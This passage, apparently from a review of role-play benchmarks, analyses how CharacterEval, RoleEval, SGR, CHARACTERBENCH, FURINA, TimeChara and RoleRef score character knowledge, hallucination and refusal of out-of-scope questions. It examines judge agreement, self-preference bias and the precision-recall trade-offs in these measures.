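The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske described a suitable method in 1959, which is to measure several qualities with several methods and look at all the correlations together. Two methods that measure the same quality should agree, which is called convergent validity. Scores for different qualities should not rise and fall together simply because they come from the same method, which is part of discriminant validity. Without discriminant validity, a benchmark's three scores could all be measuring the same thing.

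Here the qualities are exposure, accuracy and hallucination, and the methods are the two judges. The first table shows how the judges' rankings of the 15 models compare:

| | GPT-4's exposure | GPT-4's accuracy | GPT-4's hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharacterRM's exposure | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| CharacterRM's accuracy | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| CharacterRM's hallucination | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

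The second shows how each judge's scores for different qualities compare:

| Pair of scores | CharacterRM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure and accuracy | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| Exposure and hallucination | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy and hallucination | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The judges' scores for the same quality correlate fairly well, at 0.63, 0.84 and 0.82. Campbell and Fiske also wanted each of these correlations to be higher than the others in its row and column. Accuracy and hallucination narrowly meet this criterion. Exposure does not, because GPT-4's exposure ranking correlates more strongly with CharacterRM's *hallucination* ranking (0.69) than with its exposure ranking (0.63).

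Their most demanding comparison is between the two tables. Agreement between judges on one quality should be higher than the correlation between two qualities scored by one judge. For accuracy and hallucination, it is lower. GPT-4's hallucination ranking of the models correlates more strongly with its own accuracy ranking (0.95) than with CharacterRM's hallucination ranking (0.82). Reporting accuracy and hallucination separately therefore adds very little information about which model is better at what.

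Part of this agreement between the two scores is surely real. A model that knows a character well will probably both recall more facts and stay closer to the character's identity, and the definitions overlap. But out-of-scope questions should make the scores diverge, since a knowledgeable model has more to reveal. The scores don't diverge, as one would expect if CharacterEval contains few of those questions.

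GPT-4 and CharacterRM judge exposure very differently. GPT-4's three scores rise and fall together, so it seems to be mostly rating how good the reply is. CharacterRM's exposure score has almost no relation to its other two. CharacterRM ranks ChatGLM3-6B and Qwen-7B, two small general-purpose models, 2nd and 5th on exposure but 13th and 14th on hallucination. The two models apparently show a lot of knowledge but get much of it wrong or show it out of character. GPT-4 ranks them 10th and 13th on exposure, and they account for more than half of the judges' squared disagreement on that score.

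CharacterRM's version is more believable. The amount of knowledge in a reply need not match its accuracy, and CharacterRM's exposure scores follow the human ratings much better than those of GPT-4 with two examples (0.509 against 0.332). It is unclear whether CharacterRM's exposure score measures anything beyond length, because Tu and colleagues don't report how long each model's replies were.

The judges also differ on how much knowledge the replies show. CharacterRM's exposure scores average 1.87 out of 5 across the models, while GPT-4's average 4.48 for the same task. Tu and colleagues don't report the average human rating, but CharacterRM's training should have kept its scores near the human average on similar replies, so GPT-4's scores were probably too high.

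### How much 15 models can prove

With only fifteen models, these correlations are imprecise. The correlation between exposure and hallucination is 0.08 for CharacterRM, with a rough 95% interval from −0.46 to 0.58, and 0.83 for GPT-4, with an interval from 0.55 to 0.94. The two judges probably do differ on this correlation. Exposure failed its comparison by the difference between 0.63 and 0.69, which is far too small to be reliable.

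Even these intervals are a little too narrow, because the models aren't independent: eight of the 15 come from just four families, with two sizes from each. The pattern holds without GPT-3.5, which kept refusing to role-play and comes last on accuracy and hallucination with both judges. When it is left out, the correlation between exposure and hallucination is −0.10 for CharacterRM and 0.79 for GPT-4, while the correlation between accuracy and hallucination is still 0.86 and 0.94.

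The two judges are less independent than Campbell and Fiske recommended. Both scored replies from the same models, and GPT-4's prompt used examples from the guide that the annotators had followed, so their agreement may partly reflect that guide. All of these figures also compare averages for whole models. Two scores that rank the models identically could still disagree about which individual replies are bad, and knowing which are bad would help someone trying to fix a model. Checking for such disagreement would require the ratings for each reply.

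### GPT-4 as player and judge

GPT-4 was also one of the 15 models. It ranks 8th on hallucination and 5th on accuracy when CharacterRM is the judge, but 1st on both when GPT-4 is the judge. Tu and colleagues used a preview version of GPT-4 from November 2023 as the judge, so the judge and the tested model were closely related but not quite the same.

Tu and colleagues mention that GPT-4 is known to favour its own writing. The other scores fit that explanation. As a judge, GPT-4 ranks itself first on 11 of the 12 qualities, while CharacterRM ranks it first on only two, exposure and communication skills. GPT-4 ranks itself only 6th on fluency, but CharacterRM ranks it 12th.

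The judges rank GPT-4 differently on hallucination, and this accounts for nearly half of the total squared difference between their two rankings. Without GPT-4, the correlation between the rankings rises from 0.82 to 0.91, so the judges mostly agree about the other models.

CharacterRM may have ranked GPT-4 incorrectly. GPT-4 may have played Lü better than a judge trained from a smaller Chinese model could detect, or CharacterRM may have scored it lower because of its style. The human ratings offer little help in choosing between the judges, because the two judges' hallucination scores correlate with them about equally well (0.411 and 0.380). Average human ratings for each model would have settled the question. Tu and colleagues collected ratings of several models' replies but published only the correlations.

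### Does CharacterRM favour Baichuan's models?

CharacterRM may also favor Baichuan models, because it started as one. The model it scores best on hallucination is BC-NPC-Turbo, which Baichuan built for role-play. Baichuan2-13B, the chat version of the model CharacterRM was made from, is second, and Baichuan2-7B is fourth.

The best evidence that CharacterRM doesn't favour Baichuan models is that GPT-4, whose scores have no obvious reason to favour them, also ranks Baichuan2-13B second on both hallucination and accuracy, behind only itself. But GPT-4 ranks the other two Baichuan models lower on hallucination than CharacterRM does. With GPT-4 left out of both rankings, the three Baichuan models come 1st, 2nd and 4th on hallucination when CharacterRM does the scoring, and 3rd, 1st and 7th when GPT-4 does. CharacterRM also ranks InternLM-7B, which isn't a Baichuan model, three places higher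 than GPT-4 does, so a shift of this size could easily have another cause.

For CHARACTERBENCH, Zhou and colleagues trained a judge from Qwen2, an Alibaba model. On questions about the limits of a character's knowledge, it ranked Baichuan's role-playing model first of 18 in Chinese and Baichuan2-13B tied for 10th. The role-playing model therefore probably deserved its high rank in CharacterEval. The result doesn't show that CharacterRM overrated Baichuan2-13B, because the questions and many of the competing models were different. The obvious test would be to train a second CharacterRM from another company's model, using the same human ratings, and see whether the Baichuan models rank lower.

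### Averages and later uses

CharacterEval also averages the three knowledge scores with two others, for a character's behavior and manner of speaking, to measure "character consistency", so exposure makes up a fifth of the consistency score. Based on CharacterRM's scores, GPT-4 ranks 6th on this average but would rank 9th without exposure. Xingchen, a role-playing model from Alibaba with the lowest exposure score, would rise from 10th to 6th. A model that includes more of the profile in its replies can therefore score higher on consistency even if nothing else about them improves.

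Other researchers have used the same scores but sometimes changed their definitions. *Enhancing Persona Consistency for LLMs' Role-Playing using Persona-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses CharacterRM but defines a good hallucination score as avoiding "unknown or incorrect knowledge". This definition adds fabrication, but CharacterRM was trained on human ratings made under the old wording. *Enhancing Persona Following at Decoding Time via Dynamic Importance Estimation* (2026) also uses CharacterRM and keeps the original definitions.

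Both papers use these scores to evaluate new methods, so it matters how well CharacterRM's rankings agree with other evaluations. Zhou and colleagues found early evidence of weak agreement, with a rank correlation of only 0.21 between CharacterEval's overall ordering of ten models and the ordering people gave after chatting with them. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (Peng and Chen, 2026) uses CharacterEval to study another possible weakness, that a famous character's name may itself give the model clues about how to behave.

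Yuan and colleagues adopted the three definitions but had their judge label each reply as good or bad. Their seven models score between 90 and 94 out of 100 on hallucination and between 67 and 80 on accuracy. The rank correlation between exposure and hallucination, calculated from their results, is about −0.29. This is closer to CharacterRM's 0.08 than to GPT-4's 0.83, and their judge, like CharacterRM, was trained on human labels. But seven models are too few to establish much, and the scoring rules themselves push the two scores in opposite directions. One good reply earns exposure credit for the rest of a conversation, while one bad reply loses the hallucination credit, so a character who talks more about what they know has more chances to do both.

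## How can a benchmark tell a recalled fact from an invented one?

A judge can't reliably tell a recalled fact from an invented one unless it has something to check the reply against. CharacterRM had little more than a profile, and its accuracy scores correlated weakly with human ratings. Several other benchmarks supply a reference, such as an answer key or the script.

Some new tests still rely on an overall impression. The judge in *MemRole* (2026) gives one mark out of 100 for "character fidelity", which combines knowledge with personality, style, relationships and behavior. Even a high mark for knowledge alone can be less impressive than it looks. *ANIMASK* (2026) had models play characters in simulated story worlds, interviewed them and graded their knowledge out of 100. Six recent models averaged between 87 and 91, but a GPT model that played without the character descriptions still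 averaged 79 when graded against them.

### Exam questions about the character

A multiple-choice test doesn't need a judge, because its writers fix the right answers in advance. *RoleEval* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2023) has 6,000 questions about 300 celebrities and fictional characters, 200 known internationally and 100 popular mainly in China. Each question has four options and comes in Chinese and English. Of the 20 questions per figure, 17 test basic facts about their traits, relationships and experiences. The other three require combining facts, for example to work out which event came first.

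Random guessing would get 25% of the questions right. On the international figures, GPT-4 answered 73% correctly in Chinese and 76% in English. On the figures popular in China, Alibaba's Qwen-72B answered 66% correctly in Chinese but only 50% of the same questions in English. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know, it knew about 55% of the answers in Chinese and 34% in English. Newer models would surely do better than these 2023 models, but Qwen-72B's gap suggests that a model can recall a character's life in one language and have to invent parts of it in another.

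Shen and colleagues used two of the tested models to control the difficulty. They kept the questions about a figure only if GPT-4 answered 30% to 90% of them correctly, GPT-3.5 answered no more than 80% correctly, and GPT-4 led by at least 15 percentage points. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 is therefore partly a result of how the questions were selected.

The prompt only introduces some questions about celebrities or games and asks for the right option, so none of this involves role-play. Shen and colleagues reasonably call this knowledge a prerequisite for role-play, but using a fact in conversation is harder, because a model playing Beethoven has to produce Neefe's name itself rather than recognize it among the options.

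The answer options can also reveal that a question has a false premise. One question asks why Leonardo da Vinci didn't give his manuscripts to his pupil Francesco Melzi, and the correct option is that he did. A model playing Leonardo in conversation wouldn't see that option and might invent a reason. The exam can't measure this kind of invention, because the model only picks a letter.

*Staying In Character* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2026) kept the multiple-choice format but put the questions to the character. Its 4,386 questions cover eight novels, including *Dracula* and *Treasure Island*, and in 2,442 of them the character could know the answer at that point in the story. GPT-5-mini answered 36% of these correctly with only a profile and 64% with passages retrieved from the novel, but with the passages it was much worse at refusing questions the character couldn't answer. Every question has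 a refusal option, so a wrong answer may be a needless refusal rather than a false claim about the story.

### Checking a reply claim by claim

To score free conversation, Sadeq and colleagues compare each claim in a reply with the script. Their SGR dataset covers more than 2,000 characters from 1,152 stories, including film series and Shakespeare's plays. GPT-3.5 divided the scripts into 2.4 million events, of which 1.1 million are lines of speech. The dataset has 72,000 interviews, split equally between four tasks:

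- trick questions about another story, such as Anakin's friendship with Spock;
- open-ended questions about the character's own story;
- lines from the script for the character to respond to;
- questions about a particular scene.

The score takes four steps:

1. A language model lists the atomic facts in the reply, which are short claims that can each be checked separately. It replaces pronouns with names, so "Obi-Wan trained me" becomes "Obi-Wan trained Anakin".
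2. A search finds the relevant passages of the script.
3. A language model decides whether the passages support each claim.
4. Factual precision is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims.

This measure comes from *FActScore* (2023), which applied it to long factual texts. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind it: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. All three can fail in role-play. People could argue about whether a script supports Hagrid's choice of fondest memory. A wrong middle name counts as much as an invented marriage. A character's history may differ between the novel and the film.

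Sadeq and colleagues also use claim checking to improve replies. Their RoleFact method removes each claim in a draft reply that the retrieved passages don't support, unless the model affirms it at least 60% of the time when asked repeatedly. The checking instructions count the denial of a false statement as supported, as when Anakin says that he was never involved with Spock. Otherwise, the right answer to a trick question could lower the score.

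RoleFact's reported improvement in precision of "up to 18.4%" is relative. When GPT-3.5 responded to lines from the script, RoleFact raised its precision from 0.65 to 0.77, or 12 percentage points. This was the largest relative gain for GPT-3.5, but Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, had a relative gain of 24% on trick questions, from 0.50 to 0.62.

In the GPT-3.5 test, RoleFact reduced supported claims per reply only slightly, from 4.2 to 4.0. Dividing these numbers by the precision suggests that total claims per reply fell from about 6.5 to 5.2. Unsupported claims therefore fell by roughly half, from about 2.3 to 1.2.

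RoleFact deletes unsupported claims, so it should do well on a score that penalizes them, which makes the human ratings stronger evidence. Raters gave it 6.1 out of 7 for factuality, well above plain prompting, and 5.7 for informativeness, almost the same as plain prompting.

### Unsupported doesn't always mean invented

A correct claim can fail the check because the search may miss the right passage or the reference may leave the fact out. SGR's reference for *Harry Potter*, for example, is the eight film scripts. In *Character-LLM*, ChatGPT, playing Hermione, correctly recalled founding the Society for the Promotion of Elfish Welfare, but the films omit the society, so this check would count the claim as unsupported.

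A claim may also be true but come too early in the story for the character to know it. For scene questions and script lines, Sadeq and colleagues assume that the character knows only what has happened so far. They asked a model playing Harry, during his first evening at Hogwarts, what Snape's look meant. It talked about Snape's guilt and true loyalty, which Harry learns about years later. The researchers examined 500 replies by hand to separate such premature claims from other unsupported ones. On scene questions, their method, RoleFact, reduced premature claims from 26.5 to 14.7 per 100 GPT-3.5 replies.

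Another experiment by Sadeq and colleagues suggests where the correct facts come from. When they made the prompts anonymous, so that GPT-3.5 couldn't easily use its memory of the story, RoleFact's precision on trick questions fell from 0.72 to 0.56. Removing the retrieved passages instead reduced it to 0.58, so the model's memory mattered about as much as the script. Precision was also lower for less popular characters, about whom a model presumably remembers less.

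### Precision rewards saying little

Suppose someone asks two simulated Beethovens about their early life. The first says, "I was born in Bonn, and my father gave me my first music lessons." Both claims in this answer are correct.

The second says, "I was born in Bonn, where my grandfather Ludwig had led the court's music. My father Johann sang at court and gave me my first lessons. Neefe taught me composition, and I deputized for him at the organ and played the viola in the court orchestra. I gave my first public concert in Vienna, at the age of four, while my mother sewed to pay for it." The first nine of its twelve claims are correct, but the concert was in Cologne, Beethoven was seven, and the sewing is invented.

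| | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 2 | 9 |
| Wrong claims | 0 | 3 |
| Factual precision | 100% | 75% |
| Recall with K = 10 | 20% | 90% |
| F1 with K = 10 | 33% | 82% |
| F1 with K = 2 | 100% | 86% |

The short reply scores higher on precision even though it says very little. *FActScore* acknowledges this problem and leaves recall to future work. It also averages precision only over the questions a model answers, so refusing a question doesn't lower the score.

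The simplest remedy is to report the number of supported claims alongside precision, as Sadeq and colleagues do. Their results show the trade-off between the two. With plain prompting on trick questions, GPT-3.5 had a precision of 0.61 and made 3.8 supported claims per reply, while Llama-3-8B had a precision of 0.50 and made 5.0. Llama's replies therefore contained more true information, but also about twice as many unsupported claims as GPT-3.5's.

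Another remedy is to measure recall, the share of the relevant facts that a reply includes. As *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains, this is difficult because nobody can usually list every claim that an ideal answer should contain. A common workaround is to choose a number K of supported claims that would be enough. Recall is then the number of supported claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 1. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines this with precision in a score called F1@K:

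F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If no claim has support, the score is zero. The long reply scores much higher when K is 10, but the short one scores higher when K is 2. The choice of K can also reverse the ranking of real models. A rough estimate from the averages above puts GPT-3.5 ahead of Llama by 0.76 to 0.67 when K is 3, but behind by 0.47 to 0.50 when K is 10.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) avoids choosing K by compiling a list of relevant facts from documents retrieved for each question, then measuring how many of those facts the answer covers. This could work well for role-play if the list is specific to the question. If the list were the character's whole profile, a character who recited all of it in response to "hello" would have perfect recall despite giving a bad reply.

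### Questions that draw out one fact

Counting the facts in a character's replies is of little use if the conversation never calls for any. For CHARACTERBENCH, Zhou and colleagues collected 22,859 samples covering 3,956 characters, with human ratings for 11 qualities. They call a quality "dense" if every reply shows it, such as how human the character sounds, and "sparse" if it appears only when something prompts it, such as knowledge or memory.

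For sparse qualities, they write a question around a target, which is a particular piece of information that the reply should reflect. Their test of fact accuracy uses 1,776 samples about 105 celebrities and works as follows:

1. They expand each celebrity's profile with information from Baidu Baike and check it by hand.
2. They split the profile into a brief introduction and a detailed account.
3. A language model picks a fact from the detailed account and writes a question about it.
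4. The role-playing model sees only the introduction, so it has to recall the fact from its training.
5. Two people rate the reply on a four-point scale. If they disagree, a third joins them to settle the rating.

This makes a separate measure like CharacterEval's exposure score less necessary, because a reply that avoids the question fails to show the expected fact.

Giving the judge the target also helps. When Zhou and colleagues withheld the target from their trained judge, its correlation with human ratings of fact accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.52 in Chinese and from 0.88 to 0.39 in English. The target helped GPT-4 much less, probably because GPT-4 already had a lot of information about celebrities.

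A reference should matter more when the judge has little prior information about the person being imitated. For this reason, *From Memory to Behavior* (2026), which tests models that imitate social media influencers, gives its judge documents about each influencer.

The models did poorly on fact accuracy. On a five-point scale, the best scores were 3.00 in Chinese, from Qwen2-72B, and 2.71 in English, from GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus had the highest overall average in both languages but scored only 2.69 and 2.50 for fact accuracy, so a model can be the best role-player overall without being the best at recalling facts. These models are now more than two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones.

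The main weakness of this method is that it focuses on one fact per question. If a model playing Beethoven correctly names Neefe as his teacher and then invents three details about their lessons, the judge can't use the target to check those details. The fact-accuracy test also includes no fictional characters.

### Does reasoning make characters invent more?

*FURINA* measures hallucination less directly. It places 20 test characters, half established and half newly invented, in group conversations with characters from books. For each of 7,181 test lines, GPT-4.1 compares the tested model's reply with one of its own and explains which is better. It does this twice, with the replies in opposite orders. Qwen2.5-32B then searches both explanations for words related to hallucination, and a reply counts as a hallucination only if such words appear in both.

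An error counts toward this rate only if GPT-4.1 detects and reports it while comparing the replies for another quality, such as factual recall. The rate probably misses many errors, so it is more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often they hallucinate. This table gives the rates for established characters. In the last row, the model without reasoning is DeepSeek-V3 and the model with reasoning is DeepSeek-R1.

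| Model | English, no reasoning | English, reasoning | Chinese, no reasoning | Chinese, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.86% | 8.53% | 5.31% | 9.95% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.68% | 13.73% | 3.32% | 9.02% |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.31% | 13.17% | 5.84% | 6.23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.71% | 3.90% | 4.51% | 2.39% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 4.45% | 7.98% | 8.75% | 3.05% |

Larger models didn't consistently hallucinate less. Without reasoning, the largest of the three Qwen3 models had the lowest hallucination rate in English but the highest in Chinese. *FURINA* suggests that training data may matter more than size, which is plausible, but the paper doesn't test this.

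Its broader conclusion is that reasoning improves role-play but increases hallucination, though the increase is mostly a finding about Qwen3. Hallucination increased for all three Qwen3 models, in both languages and for both types of character. In Chinese, reasoning roughly halved Claude's hallucination rate and did not increase DeepSeek's. The difference for Claude in English is negligible, since the percentages fit 20 and 21 hallucinations in 539 replies. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, had the best overall role-play score in English and a hallucination rate of only 1.86% for established characters.

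Even for Qwen3, the cause is unclear because the rate is measured per reply, not per claim. If reasoning leads a model to make twice as many claims per reply, about twice as many replies could contain an error even though each claim is as reliable as before. *FURINA* cites "aggressive response strategies" as part of the cause, which could mean making more claims per reply. Scoring each claim separately would show whether precision fell or the characters just said more.

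The same problem affects the trade-off that *FURINA* reports between role-play performance and reliability. GPT-4o hallucinated in under 1% of its replies as established Chinese characters, but scored only 27 out of 100 for role-playing them, compared with 77 for DeepSeek-R1. *FURINA* attributes the low hallucination rates of models like GPT-4o to conservative replies. GPT-4o may therefore have avoided mistakes as the short-spoken Beethoven did, by saying little that could be wrong.

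Newer research outside role-play is also mixed. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but also a debate about whether this applies to models that have completed their full training. *HalluWorld* (2026) found that the effect of extended reasoning depended on the type of question. Claude Opus 4.6's error rate fell from 3.7% to 1.7% on things it could read directly in the context, but rose from 20.1% to 25.2% on questions about causes, which required it to work out how events would unfold.

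The Qwen3 results don't fully fit that pattern, which suggests that reasoning should help a model use a character's profile but hurt when the model has to fill a gap in it. For newly invented English characters, whose details are all in the prompt, reasoning raised the largest model's hallucination rate from 4.04% to 11.47%.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) examines questions where a model hallucinates at one level of reasoning but not at another, and checks whether the model answers correctly or declines to answer when it doesn't hallucinate. Role-play researchers could use the same check to see whether a character that invents less recalls more facts or declines to answer more often.

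### Comparing the methods

| Method | Reference it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, as used by Shen and colleagues | An answer key | Facts the model can't recognize | Invention in conversation |
| Multiple choice in character, as used by Tang and colleagues | An answer key and a record of what the character knows at each point | Wrong choices and mistaken refusals | Details a character would add in free conversation |
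| Factual precision, as used by Sadeq and colleagues | The script or historical record | Unsupported claims anywhere in the reply | Facts the character should have mentioned |
| Precision combined with recall | The same record, plus a value for K or a list of relevant facts | Vague replies as well as unsupported claims | Which errors matter most |
| Tailored questions, as used by Zhou and colleagues | One target fact per question | Failure to recall that fact | Inventions elsewhere in the reply |
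| Hallucination keywords, as used by *FURINA* | The profile, the conversation and the judge's own knowledge | Errors the judge mentions | Errors the judge overlooks or leaves out |

Tailored questions and claim checking would work well together. If the Beethoven character said that Neefe taught him composition in Vienna, the answer would include the target fact, but a claim check would catch the wrong city.

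But even this combination could miss a character hallucination. In an example from Tang and colleagues, Inspector Lestrade confirms a deduction that Sherlock Holmes made at Baker Street while Lestrade was elsewhere. The novel supports the deduction, so a claim check against the whole book would mark Lestrade's answer correct even though he shouldn't know it.

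## How is refusing a question the character could not answer scored?

Inspector Lestrade's mistake shows up only if the tester asks him about an event he missed and has already decided what he could know about it. Early benchmarks contain few such questions. In *TimeChara*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2024) sorted Character-LLM's 1,307 test questions by hand and found 57, or 4.4%, about things from a later era or another story. None concerned an event the character had missed, and none contained a false premise. A model could fail all 57 and hardly lower its average.

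### Six kinds of out-of-scope question

A question can be out of scope for at least six reasons, and they call for different replies.

| Reason | Question | Suitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| A later era | Beethoven: how do you write a quicksort in Python? | Puzzlement at the words |
| Another fictional world | Gandalf: why was Aunt Petunia dyeing Dudley's old clothes grey? | He has never heard of these people |
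| A later point in the character's own story | First-year Harry Potter: who is your wife? | Surprise, and no mention of Ginny |
| An event the character did not witness | First-year Hermione: did you see Harry receive the Invisibility Cloak at Christmas? | She wasn't there |
| Expertise the character lacks | Hagrid: can you prove this theorem in calculus? | It is beyond him |
| A false premise | First-year Harry: how did you become a Slytherin? | He is in Gryffindor |

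The questions for Harry and Hermione come from Ahn and colleagues, and Gandalf's comes from *Tell Me What You Don't Know* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2025). Hagrid's question is an illustration.

Dates are enough to identify questions about things from after the character's time, and the book's title is enough to identify questions about other fictional worlds. Identifying questions about later events in the story, or events the character did not witness, requires a record of what happened when and who was there. Questions beyond a character's expertise are the hardest to label, because a novel rarely mentions what a character never learned. Hagrid's expulsion from school makes it unlikely that he knows calculus, but no chapter rules it out.

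Questions with false premises don't fit well among questions a character could not answer. Harry Potter knows which house he is in, so saying he didn't know would be over-refusal. Benchmarks group these questions with the others because the model has to avoid going along with the false premise.

### Placing a character at a moment in the story

TimeChara has 10,895 questions for 14 characters from *Harry Potter*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. Each question goes to a character at a particular moment, such as Hermione at Christmas in her first year. There are five types:

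- future (2,923 questions), about events that haven't happened yet;
- past-absence (1,886), about earlier events that the character missed;
- past-presence (3,459), about earlier events that the character took part in;
- past-only with a true premise (1,379), about earlier events and people in general, such as who Dobby is;
- past-only with a false premise (1,248).

The past-absence and past-presence questions use the same wording. Ron saw Harry receive the cloak and Hermione didn't, so the same question has opposite answers for the two characters. A model that always claims the character was there will fail the past-absence questions. The past-presence questions partly check for over-refusal, because a model that always denies the character was there will fail them.

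Ahn and colleagues produced the gold labels mostly automatically:

1. They collected scenes containing dialogue. People had already selected the *Harry Potter* scenes, and GPT-4 Turbo extracted the rest.
2. GPT-4 summarized each scene's event in one sentence and listed who was physically present.
3. They inserted the summary into one of 18 templates, such as "Tell me your feelings when...", or had GPT-4 write a new question. For a false premise, GPT-4 first changed a detail, such as the person, object or place.
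4. They compared the event's book and chapter with the character's. A later event made it a future question. For an earlier event, the list of participants determined whether the character was present.
5. They expanded the type into a written label. For first-year Harry, one label forbids any awareness of his later flight to Hogwarts in an enchanted car.

GPT-4 also wrote a model reply for each question, and Ahn and colleagues had it rewrite any reply that contradicted the label. After checking the other steps, they discarded 16% of the event summaries and 22% of the false-premise questions.

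Comparing chapters is a reliable way to label events as future, at least in novels told roughly in order. The lists of participants are less reliable. Ahn and colleagues judged 97% of them correct, but paid annotators who later checked 100 examples put the average accuracy at 92%. Even the sample list in the prompt for GPT-4 wrongly includes Mrs. Figg among the people physically present in a scene where she has broken her leg and can't look after Harry.

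A larger gap is that the labels don't record which events a character has heard about. Under the label for a past event, a character can talk about the event as long as they don't misremember it. The past-absence label adds only that they mustn't claim to have been there. A character could therefore describe in detail an event that nobody had told them about. For example, Lestrade could confirm the deduction at Baker Street without penalty unless he said he had witnessed it.

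### What the judge sees, and how models did

The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, receives the question, the reply and the written label. It reasons step by step, then gives 0 if the reply contradicts the label and 1 otherwise. Character-LLM's judge had no such label and had to infer what the character could know. Ahn and colleagues labelled 300 replies by hand and found that judges matched these hand labels much more often when they had the written label.

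They also told the role-playing models where the character was in the story and not to mention anything that happens later, so the low scores below don't come from a missing instruction. The table gives the percentage of acceptable replies to a sample of 600 questions.

| Model | Future | Past-absence | Past-presence | Past-only | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 41.5 | 44.2 |
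| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.5 | 75.0 | 90.0 | 59.0 | 62.7 |
| GPT-4o | 46.0 | 74.0 | 90.0 | 65.5 | 64.5 |
| GPT-4o with Narrative-Experts | 94.5 | 84.0 | 83.0 | 68.5 | 82.2 |

GPT-3.5 scored 91% on past-presence questions but only 33% when the character had been absent, so it seems to have claimed to be present almost regardless of whether the character was. GPT-4 Turbo got 74% of the past-only questions right when their premises were true, but only 44% when they were false.

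Narrative-Experts, a method that Ahn and colleagues propose, has the model check which chapter the question refers to and whether the character was in that scene before the model speaks as the character. If the event is in the character's future or the character was absent, the model receives a warning. This roughly doubled GPT-4o's score on questions about future events.

The checks also help explain why models fail. When asked directly, GPT-4 Turbo recognized 83.5% of the future events as future, but in character it handled only 46.5% of those questions properly, so it often didn't use knowledge it had. GPT-3.5 had a different problem. With passages from the books, it recognized 89.5% of the future events, but even after the resulting warnings, only 46% of its replies were acceptable. These results support Han and colleagues' point that recognizing the limit of a character's knowledge and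 suppressing a known fact are separate skills.

Narrative-Experts improved GPT-4o's refusals but probably reduced its correct recall. GPT-4o's past-presence score fell from 90% to 83% with the method. The score is based on 100 questions, so part of the drop could be chance, but Ahn and colleagues attribute such losses to mistaken warnings, which lead characters to deny things they lived through.

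Retrieval can make refusal worse. When GPT-4 Turbo received passages from anywhere in the series, its score on future questions fell to 33.5%, presumably because some passages described events it was not supposed to know. Restricting the search to earlier chapters brought the score to 50%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, but Tang and colleagues found that retrieval also weakened refusal in GPT-5-mini.

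The score also depends on how far ahead the event lies. Ahn and colleagues took 15 questions about events late in the last *Harry Potter* book and asked them of Harry or Hermione at the start of each school year. GPT-4 Turbo handled at least 14 correctly when the event was a year or more away, but only 7 when it was in the same school year. The sample is small, but the drop is large. The same model can therefore appear very good or very bad at withholding future knowledge, depending on whether a benchmark's questions are about distant or nearby events.

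### Knowing the time without acting one's age

A role-played character can reveal nothing from later in the story and still behave like their older self. *ArcANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by putting the same scenario to a character at several stages of the story. In one scenario, a former bully contacts Harry ten years later and asks for help. Harry should refuse at an early stage, hesitate in the middle and accept late in the series.

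The benchmark has 4,854 such scenarios for 87 characters from 19 novels. A language model wrote a reference action and thought for each stage, with a cutoff chapter to exclude later events. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scores each reply from 1 to 100 on how well its action and reasoning match the reference. It also scores whether the replies change in the right direction across all stages.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 52.4 with a bare prompt that gave only the character's identity and the chapter they had reached. It scored 57.7 with the best existing method of supplying context, and 62.4 with an account of how the character had developed so far. TimeChara's context format changed the scores of all six tested models by less than one point from the bare prompt, so help with the timeline evidently does little for how a character behaves.

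Song and colleagues acknowledge that the same automatic process produced the accounts of development and the reference replies, which could favor models given the accounts. But human annotators had approved the patterns of development behind the main test, and the two models that gained most from the right character's account did not benefit from a different character's.

ArcANE also complicates the scoring of refusals. Some of its scenarios move the character to another era, and the character is supposed to engage with them. A model that had learned to respond with confusion to anything outside the character's story would do badly here, although the same response would get full marks on a question about Python. The cases differ because the model has to show how Harry would react in the bully scenario, which doesn't require him to know anything he shouldn't.

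### Refusal and ordinary performance in one average

Liu and colleagues extend TimeChara's questions into a larger dataset, RoleRef. They define refusal ability as recognizing a conflict, declining clearly with a suitable explanation, and avoiding missed refusals and over-refusal. Four of the five question types conflict with something about the character. The fifth consists of ordinary questions that check for over-refusal. GPT-4o scores each reply from 0 to 2 on several qualities.

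| Type of question | Example for Gandalf | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | How did you feel when you first saw Frodo? | 1.98 | 1.88 |
| Outside the character's world | Why was Aunt Petunia dyeing Dudley's clothes? | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Against the profile | How can I become as omnipotent as you? | 1.81 | 1.62 |
| False premise about the story | How did you use invisibility spells against the Black Riders? | 1.49 | 1.03 |
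| Event the character missed | Were you there when Goldberry said farewell to the hobbits? | 1.38 | 0.75 |
| Average | | 1.73 | 1.44 |

Llama-3-8B is almost perfect at declining questions about another world but poor at admitting that Gandalf was absent from an event. A single refusal rate would hide this difference and would depend heavily on how many questions of each type the benchmark included. GPT-4o came first among the 11 models, but it also wrote the questions and judged the answers, so its lead should be treated with some caution.

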